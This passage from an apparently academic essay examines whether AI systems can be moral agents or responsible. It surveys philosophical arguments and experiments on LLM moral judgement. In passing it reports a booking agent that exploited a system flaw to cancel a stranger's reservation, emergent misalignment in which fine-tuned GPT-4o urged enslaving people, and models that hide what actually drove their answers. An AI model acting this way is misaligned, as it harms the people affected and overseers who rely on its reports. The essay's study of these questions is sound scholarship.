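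Keshet's best reply is that a model may produce sophisticated moral arguments without treating their conclusions as binding. It may assert in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises, and in another write a justification for breaking them. People contradict themselves too, but someone who notices the contradiction is under pressure to give up one of the claims, and her friends will remember which one she kept. A language model that concedes the point in one conversation starts the next with the same weights, so nothing has changed unless its developers have given it some form of memory. This difference is real, though engineers may be able to reduce it.

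### Bacteria and toasters

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* that current AI systems lack even the basic agency of a bacterium, which constantly adjusts to its surroundings to survive. In their view, an AI system only optimises an outcome that someone else specified, and a language model responds mechanically to prompts.

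The distinction between the bacterium and the machine is the weakest part of their case. The bacterium didn't choose survival as its goal, so a fixed goal can't disqualify the machine. The booking agent also did more than "mechanically" suggests, since it came across a flaw in an unfamiliar system and exploited it. A better ground for the distinction would be that a bacterium's activity keeps it alive, whereas nothing happens to a language model if the booking falls through.

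Formosa and colleagues make a stronger case against personal autonomy. They require authenticity, which means that an agent's values are its own and don't result from manipulation or oppression. They also require competency, which includes being able to examine those values and having attitudes such as self-respect. A language model can output "I respect myself" without having any self-respect. Autonomy also requires worthwhile options. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a man stuck in a pit who can choose only whether to drink a drop of water now or later, and who therefore hardly directs his own life. Formosa and colleagues compare current AI systems to people formed by strongly oppressive socialisation, because training imposes values on them that they cannot critically revise.

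However, being raised under oppression doesn't remove a person's responsibility. A man whose community taught him from childhood to despise his neighbours may be less free than others in what he values. We may blame him less for attacking one of them, but few would excuse him altogether. So if AI systems lack responsibility entirely, imposed values can't be the whole explanation.

Formosa and colleagues allow that future systems could have limited moral agency, even without consciousness. They use the philosopher James Moor's four levels of ethical agency and illustrate the lower three with toasters. The first toaster has an ethical impact because it can burn your hand. The second has a warning light because its designer wanted to prevent burns. The third would switch on the light because it had worked out that it ought to warn people. Moor's highest level adds consciousness, intentionality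 and free will. Formosa and colleagues think that a system at the third level might count as a limited moral agent if it could weigh competing principles across a wide range of new situations. They suggest that the most promising design would combine learning from examples with ethical principles that supervise the learning. But designers would choose those principles, so the comparison with oppressive socialisation would seem to apply to such a system even more clearly than to present ones. The best way to reconcile this comparison with the possibility of limited moral agency is to suppose that such agency can exist without full personal autonomy.

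### Moral entities that are not moral agents

Deborah Johnson argues in *Computer systems* (2006) that computers are moral entities but not moral agents. She holds that their behaviour meets four of the five traditional conditions of moral agency but fails the remaining one, because computers have no intentions to act that arise from an agent's freedom. She still places them in the moral realm, unlike rocks, because people build purposes into them. In Tollon's example, a user types words into a search engine, which then carries out steps that a programmer designed. Johnson sees a "triad of intentionality" here, that of the designer, the user and the system, and holds that the system's intentionality is wholly a product of the other two.

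Johnson's argument fits a hand-written search engine better than a trained agent. In the Australian case, as far as anyone has reported, neither the developers nor the user asked for another customer's removal. One can still say that the removal resulted from what they designed and requested, but it is much less clear that it expressed anything they intended. Johnson can treat the system's purposes as nothing more than theirs only if it did.

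Her other claim, that only humans have the necessary freedom, rests on libertarianism about free will, the view that people have free will and could not have it if earlier causes fixed all their choices. Tollon points out that many philosophers reject this view, so it is a weak basis for distinguishing people from machines.

Tollon is equally critical of the reverse inference, from a machine's autonomy to its responsibility. He quotes Robert Sparrow's remark that "autonomy and moral responsibility go hand in hand". Tollon imagines a military drone that flies without human control from take-off and strikes a location that a person entered beforehand. The strike kills civilians because the location was wrong. The drone had operational autonomy throughout, but a person made the error, and nobody would blame the drone.

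This is an easy case, though, because a person made an identifiable mistake. If the drone had picked the target itself, there might be no human to blame, but that alone wouldn't make the drone any more capable of recognising a reason to spare the people below.

### Whether moral agency requires feeling

Philosophers use the word "zombie" for an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a human being but has no experiences. It would give to charity and apologise for its mistakes, but never feel sympathy or remorse. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that such a creature could not be a moral agent, and that algorithms, which she regards as partial zombies, can't be moral agents either.

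Véliz goes through eight senses of autonomy distinguished by the philosopher Nomy Arpaly and finds most of them irrelevant to moral agency. One is the ability to get by without help, which even a tornado has. The two that matter are self-government and responsiveness to reasons, and she argues that algorithms have neither. If a robot offers to carry someone's heavy shopping, the strain on the person's arms would be a reason for a human helper, but in Véliz's view it is only an instruction for the robot, which has no desires and no idea what aching arms feel like. She also describes algorithms that find customers for expensive, low-quality colleges by looking for people in poor areas who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. The software cannot question whether this is wrong and choose to do something else.

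These examples rest on a view that Véliz takes from David Hume, that beliefs alone don't move anyone to act morally. People flinch from doing harm because they imagine it and remember what pain is like. She argues that without feeling, "values" are only items on a list with numbers attached.

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, replies directly to Véliz, who co-supervised Semler's doctoral thesis. Semler argues that an entity without experiences could still have the capacities that moral agency requires. Believing that Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything, and wanting a marker to write on a whiteboard need not either. Such an entity could also have most of the concept of pain, because it could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. If it believed that helping a stranger was right, wanted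 to do what was right and helped for that reason, it would be acting for a moral reason. Véliz says that an agent must feel the pull of a reason to change course. Semler answers that this describes how humans often decide, and that we wouldn't call someone unresponsive to reasons because we learned that no feelings had influenced her decisions.

Véliz cites psychopaths as evidence that intelligence without moral emotion doesn't produce moral agency. Semler suggests that psychopaths may understand morality and choose to ignore it, or lack the motivation to follow it. The second explanation gives Véliz some support, because it is hard to say what would motivate a being to which nothing mattered. But Semler seems right that nobody has shown that lacking motivation is the same as lacking feeling.

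Véliz wrote in 2021 that one cannot persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons and can only program it differently. This part of her case is out of date, because a user can now often change what a language model does by typing an objection, although this doesn't prove that the model takes the objection as a reason. She also worries that blaming machines, which cannot be punished in any real sense, would let their makers escape blame. That is a good argument against practices that shift blame, but not evidence about what machines can do. In principle, a machine and its maker could both be fully to blame for the same harm, as two people can be.

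*Artificial Moral Agency* uses the example of a "Moral Decision Machine" to separate responding to moral reasons from moral autonomy. The machine has a vast database of decisions that people have made over hundreds of years. In each new situation, it finds a relevantly identical one and does what the human did. The thesis argues that the machine responds adequately to moral reasons without emotions or consciousness, but cannot be responsible because it always defers to other people's moral judgment. One might doubt the first claim, since deciding which past cases are relevantly identical already takes moral judgment. The second claim is persuasive. A person who always did what her priest would have done might behave very well, but she would not be binding herself to anything she had recognised as right. A language model doesn't look up cases, and it can respond to situations nobody has recorded.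 But it learned to do so from human writing and human ratings, so it is fair to ask how much of its moral judgment is borrowed.

### Values that someone else installed

Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), grant robots everything the previous critics deny them, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their values. They argue that such robots might still not be responsible, because responsibility also depends on how an agent acquired its capacities.

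The argument relies on a story by Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost every minute. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but cares about many other things more than philosophy, for reasons she has worked out over years. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he secretly hires brainwashers, who replace Beth's competing values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, loves it, and endorses her new life whenever she reflects on it. The two are now alike in every relevant psychological respect, yet Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. If so, autonomy depends on an agent's history as well as its current psychology.

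Mele explains the difference in terms of compulsion. Roughly, a value is compelled if the agent can't get rid of it or greatly weaken it and didn't arrange this herself. He extends the idea to beings that never had earlier values. If a devil created an agent with values it could never shed, those values would be compelled from the start. Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are in this position. A robot can learn a great deal, even things its designers could not predict, but it needs an objective before it will do anything, such as a reward function that scores its results. The designers supply the objective, and the robot cannot drop it.

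The argument needs some adjustment for language models. A reward function shapes a model's weights during training, but the trained model need not contain that function or try to maximise it. If the model has values, they are whatever dispositions training left in its weights. Most of the argument still applies, because the model didn't choose those values and can't change its weights by thinking.

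The unpredictability of trained systems doesn't support the case for the model's autonomy either. The dean need not have known what Beth would write, only that she would write a lot. Similarly, a developer can instil a disposition such as persistence without foreseeing any of the acts it leads to.

The obvious objection is that people don't choose their first values either. Derk Pereboom uses this to argue that nobody is blameworthy if earlier causes determine what people do. In each of his four stories, Professor Plum kills a man named White for personal gain. In the first, neuroscientists control Plum's brain states with a radio-like device. In the second, they programmed him at the beginning of his life. In the third, a rigorous upbringing made him what he is, and in the fourth, ordinary causes did. According to a summary by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Plum's decision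 meets the usual compatibilist conditions for responsibility every time. Pereboom claims that Plum isn't responsible in the first story and that nothing relevant changes from one story to the next, so he isn't responsible in the last.

*Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) describes two ways compatibilists can resist the manipulation argument. Those who give a "hard-line" reply accept that the stories are alike and insist that even the manipulated Plum is responsible. Those who give a "soft-line" reply argue that manipulation differs from ordinary causes in a relevant way.

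Training an AI system is closest to the second story, because developers shape its dispositions in advance and then let it run. Someone who takes the hard line and blames Plum in that story could not excuse an equally capable machine just because of its origin. If Pereboom is right and determinism is true, neither people nor machines deserve blame. Hakli and Mäkelä conclude that people can be responsible while fully capable robots are not. Their conclusion therefore requires a soft-line reply that separates programming from upbringing. *Designing responsible agents* (2025) goes further and rejects their conclusion, arguing that designed agents can be responsible under every mainstream theory of responsibility, although they are much harder to design under some.

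### What could separate training from upbringing

One candidate is deliberate design, since developers intend a model to be helpful, whereas evolution has no intentions. But parents also try to make their children honest, and the honesty is no less the children's own. Nor would Beth's new values be any more her own if a brain tumour had caused them instead of a dean. Hakli and Mäkelä accept this last point, since on Mele's account the source of a compelled value need not be an agent. Many of a trained system's dispositions are also accidental. If the booking agent's readiness to remove a stranger was a side effect that no developer wanted, this criterion would oddly count it as more the agent's own than the helpfulness developers had worked to instil.

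History looks more promising, because Beth lost values that she had developed herself. Neither a new AI system nor a newborn child has such values to lose. Mele has more recently taken up this comparison, asking whether an imaginary "instant agent", created as an adult with no past, could be responsible for anything, and how an ordinary child first becomes responsible. If responsibility always required a history of responsible choices, no one could ever become responsible, because a child's first responsible act has no earlier ones to depend on.

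The remaining ability is revising one's values. Hakli and Mäkelä describe a boy whose tyrannical father, a soldier, raises him to be a soldier too. He becomes a mercenary, grows uneasy after years of killing, rejects nearly everything he was taught and becomes a peace activist. His father instilled these early values in him but left him able to discard them. Hakli and Mäkelä doubt that a robot could discard the objective its designers gave it in the same way.

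Even this difference is one of degree. Humans have drives they can't shed, such as the desire to avoid pain, but we still hold them responsible for at least some of their actions. *Artificial Moral Agency* distinguishes local manipulation, which affects an agent's conduct only in certain circumstances, from global manipulation, which alters its whole way of making decisions. An agent with a single fixed drive can still be responsible if it can reconsider most of what it does about that drive. An AI system with one fixed objective and a real capacity to revise everything else might therefore be no less capable of responsibility than a person.

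Current language models seem to be a long way from being able to revise their own values. A person who regrets her ambition can work on it for years, with help from friends who argue with her, and end up caring less about success. A model can criticize its own conduct, but doing so does not change its weights. If the booking agent's developers retrained the model never to cancel other people's reservations, its conduct would improve without the model revising its own values.

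## Whether present systems act on reasons of their own

Experiments can settle part of the dispute between List and Keshet. List considers the objection that a language model may give different answers to different users or prompts, which would suggest that it lacks stable beliefs and goals. He replies by citing the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that accurate beliefs could help a model predict text, and that whether it has them is "largely an empirical matter". Keshet cites experimental evidence that language models do not reliably track human-like moral reasoning.

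Fischer and Ravizza's idea of reasons-responsiveness suggests that a system acting on reasons should change its verdict when the reasons change enough and keep it when only the wording changes.

### When only the wording changes

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates a bias in language models with a pair of questions. Suppose you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. Would you leave the call to help? Would you stay on the call rather than help? Anyone who answers no to one should answer yes to the other, but language models tend to answer no to both.

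In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 dilemmas to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. In the moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, the models recommended doing nothing more often than people did. In a second experiment, with 474 people, most of the models, unlike the people, also tended to answer "no", so their advice reversed depending on how the question was worded. Both results held in a third experiment, with 491 people and everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit.

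Wording affects people's choices too. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, 72% of participants chose a programme that would save 200 of 600 people for certain over a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. When the experimenters described the same programme as one under which 400 people would die, only 22% chose it. Hardly anyone concludes from this that people cannot act on reasons. Still, those participants were reacting to a description of deaths, which do matter, whereas a lean towards the word "no" has nothing to do with the case.

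These biases seem to come from training. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a comparison of three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version showed both biases. The version trained only to predict text did not, and neither did one trained further on data from psychology experiments.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, examined what lies behind such answers, using ten newer models, twenty dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. Take a dilemma in which one course breaks a moral rule for the greater good. Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses that course when "yes" is the endorsing answer, and p₋ the probability when "no" is. Then

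stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1, and bias = p₊ − p₋

A model that endorses a course of action 30% of the time when endorsing it means saying "yes", and 90% of the time when it means saying "no", has a stance of +0.2, slightly in favour, and a bias of −0.6, a strong pull towards "no". Huang also varied the order of the options to separate the effect of the word from the effect of its position. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning switched off, had a bias of −0.91, of which −0.70 came from the word and −0.21 from its position. Some newer models had almost no bias on this measure but tended to choose the affirmative verdict, whatever symbol stood for it.

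Despite these biases, Huang found some stability in the models' stances. When the models rated each course of action on a scale, their stances varied little across 24 versions of the question. When they answered in their own words, 97.5% of the answers committed to one course, and the stances they expressed agreed well with the ratings (median correlation 0.87).

This result favors List's view, since one would expect it from a system that has a fairly stable attitude but reports it poorly, like a voter who misreads the ballot. Keshet could reply that a stable pattern is still only a pattern, and that these well-known dilemmas may have been in the models' training data. Huang accepts that they may have been, and never changed the text of the stories themselves.

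### When the story or the stakes change

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, did change the stories. They put nine models in three simulated jobs, each ending in a single decision. In the first, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak. It has been told to wait for legal review, but the evidence suggests that waiting will cause a spill. In the second, the agent must decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, it must either answer a customer's question about data privacy or refer them to a web page.

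The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each story and raised the stakes in five steps, with 100 runs for every combination. They also wrote clear-cut versions, in which everyone affected and everyone in authority favoured the same option. They then scored each model on four things:

- stability, meaning that paraphrases make no difference;
- monotonicity, meaning that rising stakes push the verdict in one direction, if they move it at all;
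- decisiveness, meaning that the model does not choose as if by tossing a coin;
- Pareto viability, meaning that it picks the option everyone favours in the clear-cut versions.

Monotonicity is the net change in the verdict rate divided by the total movement, apart from a correction for chance. If a model intervenes in 20%, 40%, 60%, 50% and 70% of runs as the leak gets worse, the net change is 50 points and the total movement is 70, so it scores 0.71. Nothing in the case justifies the dip from 60% to 50%, because the leak only got worse. The overall score is the fourth root of the product of the four scores, so a zero on any of them makes it zero.

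No model did well throughout. Average scores ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical leak but 0.21 on data privacy. Eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 percentage points between paraphrases in at least one scenario, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 shifted by up to 99. The models handled changes in the stakes much better. Only five of the 27 combinations of model and scenario scored below 0.9 for monotonicity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the more expensive plan in 96% of runs when the extra cost was trivial, and in 2% when it was half the customer's monthly pension.

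So the same model can respond sensibly to reasons but erratically when the wording changes. Libert and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have an underlying policy that the wording partly obscures, or it may have no policy and give verdicts that simply depend on the wording. Huang's results favour the first explanation for familiar dilemmas, but they can't exclude the second for tasks that are new to the model.

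The test is limited because it includes no human comparison and gives full marks for monotonicity to a model that ignores the stakes altogether. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was perfectly decisive about data privacy, but its score of 0.43 on the clear-cut versions means that it picked the option nobody wanted in about 29% of those runs. In some, it still chose to give details after the legal team had warned that the documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online. From the outside, this looks rather like a commitment that the model failed to drop when the reasons for it had gone.

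Another experiment bears on List's condition of causal control, which requires that a system with the same goal would do the same in similar circumstances. Libert and colleagues ran an insider-trading scenario 300 times at each of several temperature settings. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5.3% of runs at a temperature of 0 and in 53.3% at 0.6. Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 almost never did at any temperature. Goals explain the behavior of those two models well. For DeepSeek V3.1 at 0.6, the explanation would also have to include the operator's choice of a setting at which the model broke the rules about half the time.

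The results are milder for everyday conflicts. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models assign blame in 2,939 posts in which Reddit users asked whether they had behaved badly. Small edits, such as a different time of day, flipped 7.5% of verdicts. This is hardly more than noise, because 4–13% of verdicts changed when the models were rerun with nothing altered. Retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3%. Some of those flips may be reasonable, since a reader can fairly trust a neutral account more than the narrator's own. The effect of the instructions is harder to defend. Verdicts agreed only 67.6% of the time between two arrangements of the same task, such as giving the verdict before or after the explanation.

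Fischer and Ravizza set a higher standard for recognising reasons than for acting on them, and models seem better at recognising them. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases, then repeated the task with the same cases embedded in distracting stories, irrelevant details or old chat logs. The number of features listed often changed, but their content stayed much the same, as measured by a program that compares the meanings of texts. However, a system could list the right features without any of them influencing its decisions.

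In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested how context affects the moral verdicts of 22 models. Many people who would not smuggle illegal medicine for a stranger would do it for their own child. Sauter and Schirmer added a personal tie like this to dilemmas about breaking a moral rule, spelled out the benefits of breaking it, or described the suffering vividly. Most models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. A survey of 132 people found shifts of similar size, but the personal tie had the largest effect on people (12.2 points), whereas most models responded most to the benefits.

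Not all of these changes add new reasons. The benefits were usually implicit in the original story, so a model that changes its verdict when someone spells them out may be reacting to emphasis. The personal tie is a better test because it changes the facts. Sauter and Schirmer also found a pattern of activity inside the models that they could strengthen or weaken to make the verdicts more or less sensitive to context. This fits List's account, because the pattern looks like an internal state that makes a difference to the choice. Keshet's claim that statistical correlations rather than reasons govern these systems fits the 99-point swings well, but it is hard to reconcile with a model that stops recommending a plan as the plan becomes ruinous.

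### Whether the preferences fit together

List allows a desire to be a ranking of possible outcomes, and Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, went looking for such rankings. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property, and made them choose one of each pair. They then fitted a utility to every outcome, with a mean μ and a variance σ², so that the probability of choosing x over y is

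P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference in utility into a probability. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The choices became more consistent as models grew larger. Random choices between pairs of options would produce a cycle, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x, in a quarter of all triples. For the largest models the rate was below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in a meaningful sense, including some that no developer would want, such as valuing AI systems above people.

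Other researchers attribute much of the apparent pattern in models' values to how the models are tested. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that moral answers changed when they relabelled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", and concluded that earlier claims about models' moral judgements could not stand. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) describes work by Rozen and colleagues in which the apparent consistency of a model's values depended strongly on how the researchers elicited them. Mazeika and colleagues guarded against the effect of option order by presenting every pair in both orders and combining the answers. A model that always picks the first option is then scored as indifferent, which avoids recording a false preference but doesn't distinguish that model from one that is really indifferent.

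A ranking that appears only in questionnaires would also fail List's condition of causal control. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, and rankings fitted to some of each model's choices predicted 94.4% of its other choices on average. But the paper also reports a gap between these rankings and what the models did when researchers used the preferred outcomes as incentives. Someone who consistently ranks charity above holidays, but works no harder when charity is at stake, has given little evidence of a desire. Keshet would add that researchers fitted the ranking from outside, and that a good fit doesn't make an outcome matter to the model.

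### How easily training rewrites conduct

If a model had values of its own, one might expect them to be somewhat hard to change through further training. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained nothing about ethics or politics. The researchers then asked the model open questions on unrelated subjects. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers gave malicious advice, argued that AI should enslave people, or were misaligned in similar ways. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

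In a control experiment, the code was just as insecure, but the users said they needed it for a computer security class. That model showed no such change. The insecure code alone therefore can't explain the effect, which depended on whether supplying the code betrayed the users or helped them.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found a likely mechanism. They compared the activity inside a model before and after such training, and identified a feature that was also strongly active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening this feature made the model behave badly, and weakening it had the opposite effect. The model had apparently learned from human writing how villains behave, and the simplest way to fit the new examples was to act like one in general. Further training on a few hundred harmless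 examples restored its earlier conduct.

List can find support even here. Saying that the model now behaves like someone who doesn't care whom they harm lets us predict its answers to questions about boredom or politics, which no description of the coding examples would let us do. List's test requires only that the explanation in terms of character work better than its rivals, and it does. But the ease of the change favours Keshet. Someone committed to honesty who takes a job that requires small deceptions may well be corrupted by it, but she will probably notice, and may object or resign. As far as anyone can tell, GPT-4o had no means of defending its earlier character.

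Training can also improve a model's consistency without improving its judgement. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that further training a model on its own moral arguments reduced how often its verdicts flipped with the order of the options, from 14.3% to 6.6%. But the model also accepted the user's framing of a conflict more often (7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%), and it sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before. Developers can train for stability directly, so stable verdicts are weaker evidence of commitment than they seem.

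### What models report about themselves

Keshet requires an agent to take its actions as its own, which would be difficult for a system with no access to why it acted. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of pathways estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

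People do this too. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that shoppers tended to prefer the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings and then praised its quality.

Some self-reports depend on the model's internal state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey planted the pattern of activity for a concept in a model and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it almost never reported one when Lindsey had planted nothing. This conflicts with Keshet's statement that there is no evidence of self-attribution, though occasionally detecting a planted concept is much less than attributing an action to oneself.

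Developers make self-reports harder to interpret by training models to have a certain character. OpenAI publishes its aims in the Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave. On 29 October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that more capable models need judgement in situations that no instruction covers, and that it is exploring ways to teach them why the principles matter as well as what they are. If such training works, a model will say that it values honesty whether or not that value guides its conduct, because the training also taught it to say so.

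The Model Spec is good evidence of what OpenAI wants but much weaker evidence of what its models learn. List would ask whether the values in it explain what the model does, and would not count their coming from a company as an objection. For Keshet, the document records commitments that people at OpenAI have made. It makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation of the other four values, and the model is to exercise its judgement within boundaries that OpenAI sets. There is a good deal to be said for this as a safety measure, but OpenAI is not trying to build a system that governs itself by its own aims.

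### What no behavioural test could settle

Keshet makes two easily confused claims. The first is that reasons do not govern what language models do. Experiments can test this directly, and so far they suggest that reasons govern it partly and unreliably. The second is that a model's states mean nothing to the model itself. If a future system ignored every paraphrase, responded properly to every change in the stakes, resisted corrupting training and reported its own workings accurately, List would have excellent grounds for calling it an agent with free will. Keshet could accept all these results and still deny that the system had committed itself to anything, because on Keshet's view, success in predicting a system from its supposed beliefs is not evidence about whether those beliefs exist for the system.

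Examining a network's internals would only partly settle whether it acts on reasons of its own. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) discusses what Haas and colleagues call the "facsimile problem", which is that nothing in a language model's design guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning the answer displays. Current methods for tracing that process cannot yet confirm that a verdict rests on the morally relevant facts. Better methods might, and that would address the suspicion that the model is merely imitating moral reasoning. But even someone who accepts that the right states are present and play the right role could still ask whether they mean anything to the machine.

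Behaviour also can't show whether a system's values are its own. Hakli and Mäkelä's argument depends on how an agent came by its values, and two systems with identical weights will pass or fail the same tests even if one somehow formed its values itself and the other got them from a developer.

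## The argument that learning machines leave no one responsible

If an AI system can't answer for what it does, one would expect the people who built it or used it to answer instead. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that this often fails when machines learn, because those people lack the control that fair blame requires. He was writing about elevators, diagnostic programs and robot pets, but much of the later debate starts from his argument. It can be set out like this:

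1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between courses of action in the light of them.
2. The people who make or operate a machine have that control over something it does only if they could have predicted or prevented it.
3. Some machines change the rules they act on while in use, and neither maker nor operator can predict or prevent the particular things these machines then do.
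4. So it is unfair to hold the maker or the operator responsible for those things.
5. Society cannot do without such machines.
6. So society faces a growing class of harms for which it cannot fairly hold anyone responsible.

Matthias takes the first premise from Fischer and Ravizza. In the second, he extends it from people's control over their own acts to their control over machines, and the argument depends mostly on this premise. Getting from the fourth step to the sixth also requires the assumption that the machine itself can't be responsible. Matthias doesn't argue for this because he is concerned only with whether people are responsible.

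He also treats moral responsibility and legal liability together. This is a mistake, or at least an overstatement, because strict liability doesn't depend on control. The argument is more plausible if it is only about blameworthiness.

### How a manual passes control to the operator

Matthias thinks the operating manual determines who is responsible for what an ordinary machine does. The manual specifies how the machine will respond to the operator's actions. This gives the operator control, because she can choose an action knowing what will follow. By using the machine as specified, she accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from the specification, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. For everyday objects, the "manual" may be common knowledge. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer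 is responsible.

Sometimes neither party is responsible. Matthias imagines a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars by radio. The signal takes 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm blocks the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias would blame nobody and let society bear the cost.

He then gives the vehicle a program that learns. The vehicle films the ground it crosses, records how difficult the crossing was, and avoids ground that looks like the difficult stretches. If it falls into a hole, the technician can say that he gave no command. The programmer can say that the method was sensible and the code correct, and that the vehicle acted on images it had collected on Mars.

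When a machine learns, its manufacturer gives up control without the operator gaining it, because a manual can list only the reactions that its writer already knows. A manufacturer can write that the vehicle "adapts to terrain", but that won't help the technician foresee what it will do at the next slope.

### From written code to agents out of sight

Matthias describes this loss of control as a gradual change in the programmer's job. At first, she writes every statement, so the program's errors are hers and she can rightly be blamed for them.

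A programmer gives up a little control when she writes an expert system, a program that draws conclusions from a stock of facts and rules. She may not know in what order the program will search them, but she can still read and correct each one. A neural network has no such rules for her to read, so she can only test it and infer from the results what it has learned. She can't see what it has failed to learn.

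With reinforcement learning, or training by reward, the programmer loses more control if the system keeps learning in use, because each test describes a system that has since changed. She also can't remove all errors, even in principle, because the system improves by trying things out. Genetic programming reduces her control further, since an automated process of variation and selection writes the program. Finally, an agent may act where she can't see it, so she learns of a fault only when it is too late to step in. Matthias describes the programmer at this stage as a "creator of software organisms".

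This history is broadly right about what programmers can read and foresee, but it leaves out the developer's choice of data, rewards and tests. These choices let her shape what the system tends to do, even though she knows less about each step it takes.

### The executive on the 34th floor

Matthias's example of an adaptive elevator system shows both the appeal of the argument and its main weakness. The system learns the traffic patterns in an office tower to minimise the time people spend waiting and travelling. It has to keep learning because the traffic changes. If there is a week-long conference on the 34th floor, idle elevators should wait there only until it ends.

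One day an adaptive elevator system leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, though nobody ordered it to skip his floor. He misses a business meeting, which causes considerable financial damage. The manufacturer can say that it could neither predict nor prevent this delay because the system had by then adjusted its own parameters to the building. Even a mathematical proof that the system will eventually reach the lowest possible overall waiting time would cover only the long run. Matthias similarly rejects statistical forecasts because they don't guarantee against individual errors.

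He presents the delay as a mistake on the way to better performance, but it could equally result from the objective the manufacturer set. Suppose 1,000 people use the elevators in a day and each waits 30 seconds. A new pattern cuts the wait to 28 seconds for 999 of them but raises it to 1,800 seconds for the other person. The 999 save 1,998 seconds and the other person loses 1,770, so total waiting time falls by 228 seconds, and a system that minimises the total will adopt the new pattern.

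Suppose the designers had instead set the system to minimise the sum of the squared waiting times. The one long wait would add about 3.2 million to that sum, while the shorter waits would reduce it by only about 116,000, so the system would reject the pattern. The manufacturer could have worked out that the original objective permitted such delays, and could have changed it or set a maximum wait, even though it could not have known that this executive would be stranded on this day.

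Another of Matthias's cases has the same weakness. A program looks for lung cancer in microscope images, in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers have made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but as a result it gives more false alarms, which can cause patients great distress and expense. Matthias says the programmer can't justly be blamed for a false alarm if the program's limits are clearly known. He may be right, but not because the false alarms were unforeseeable, since the designers foresaw them and chose them as the lesser evil.

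The robot pet is a better example. Matthias imagines an advanced version of Sony's AIBO that discovers at home that galloping saves battery power, and then runs into a small child. The robot became more dangerous after the family bought it, and neither the parents nor the manufacturer chose the gallop. Even here, the manufacturer had decided to let a toy used around children change how it walks, and could have limited its speed.

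### Blame for the sale, and machines society needs

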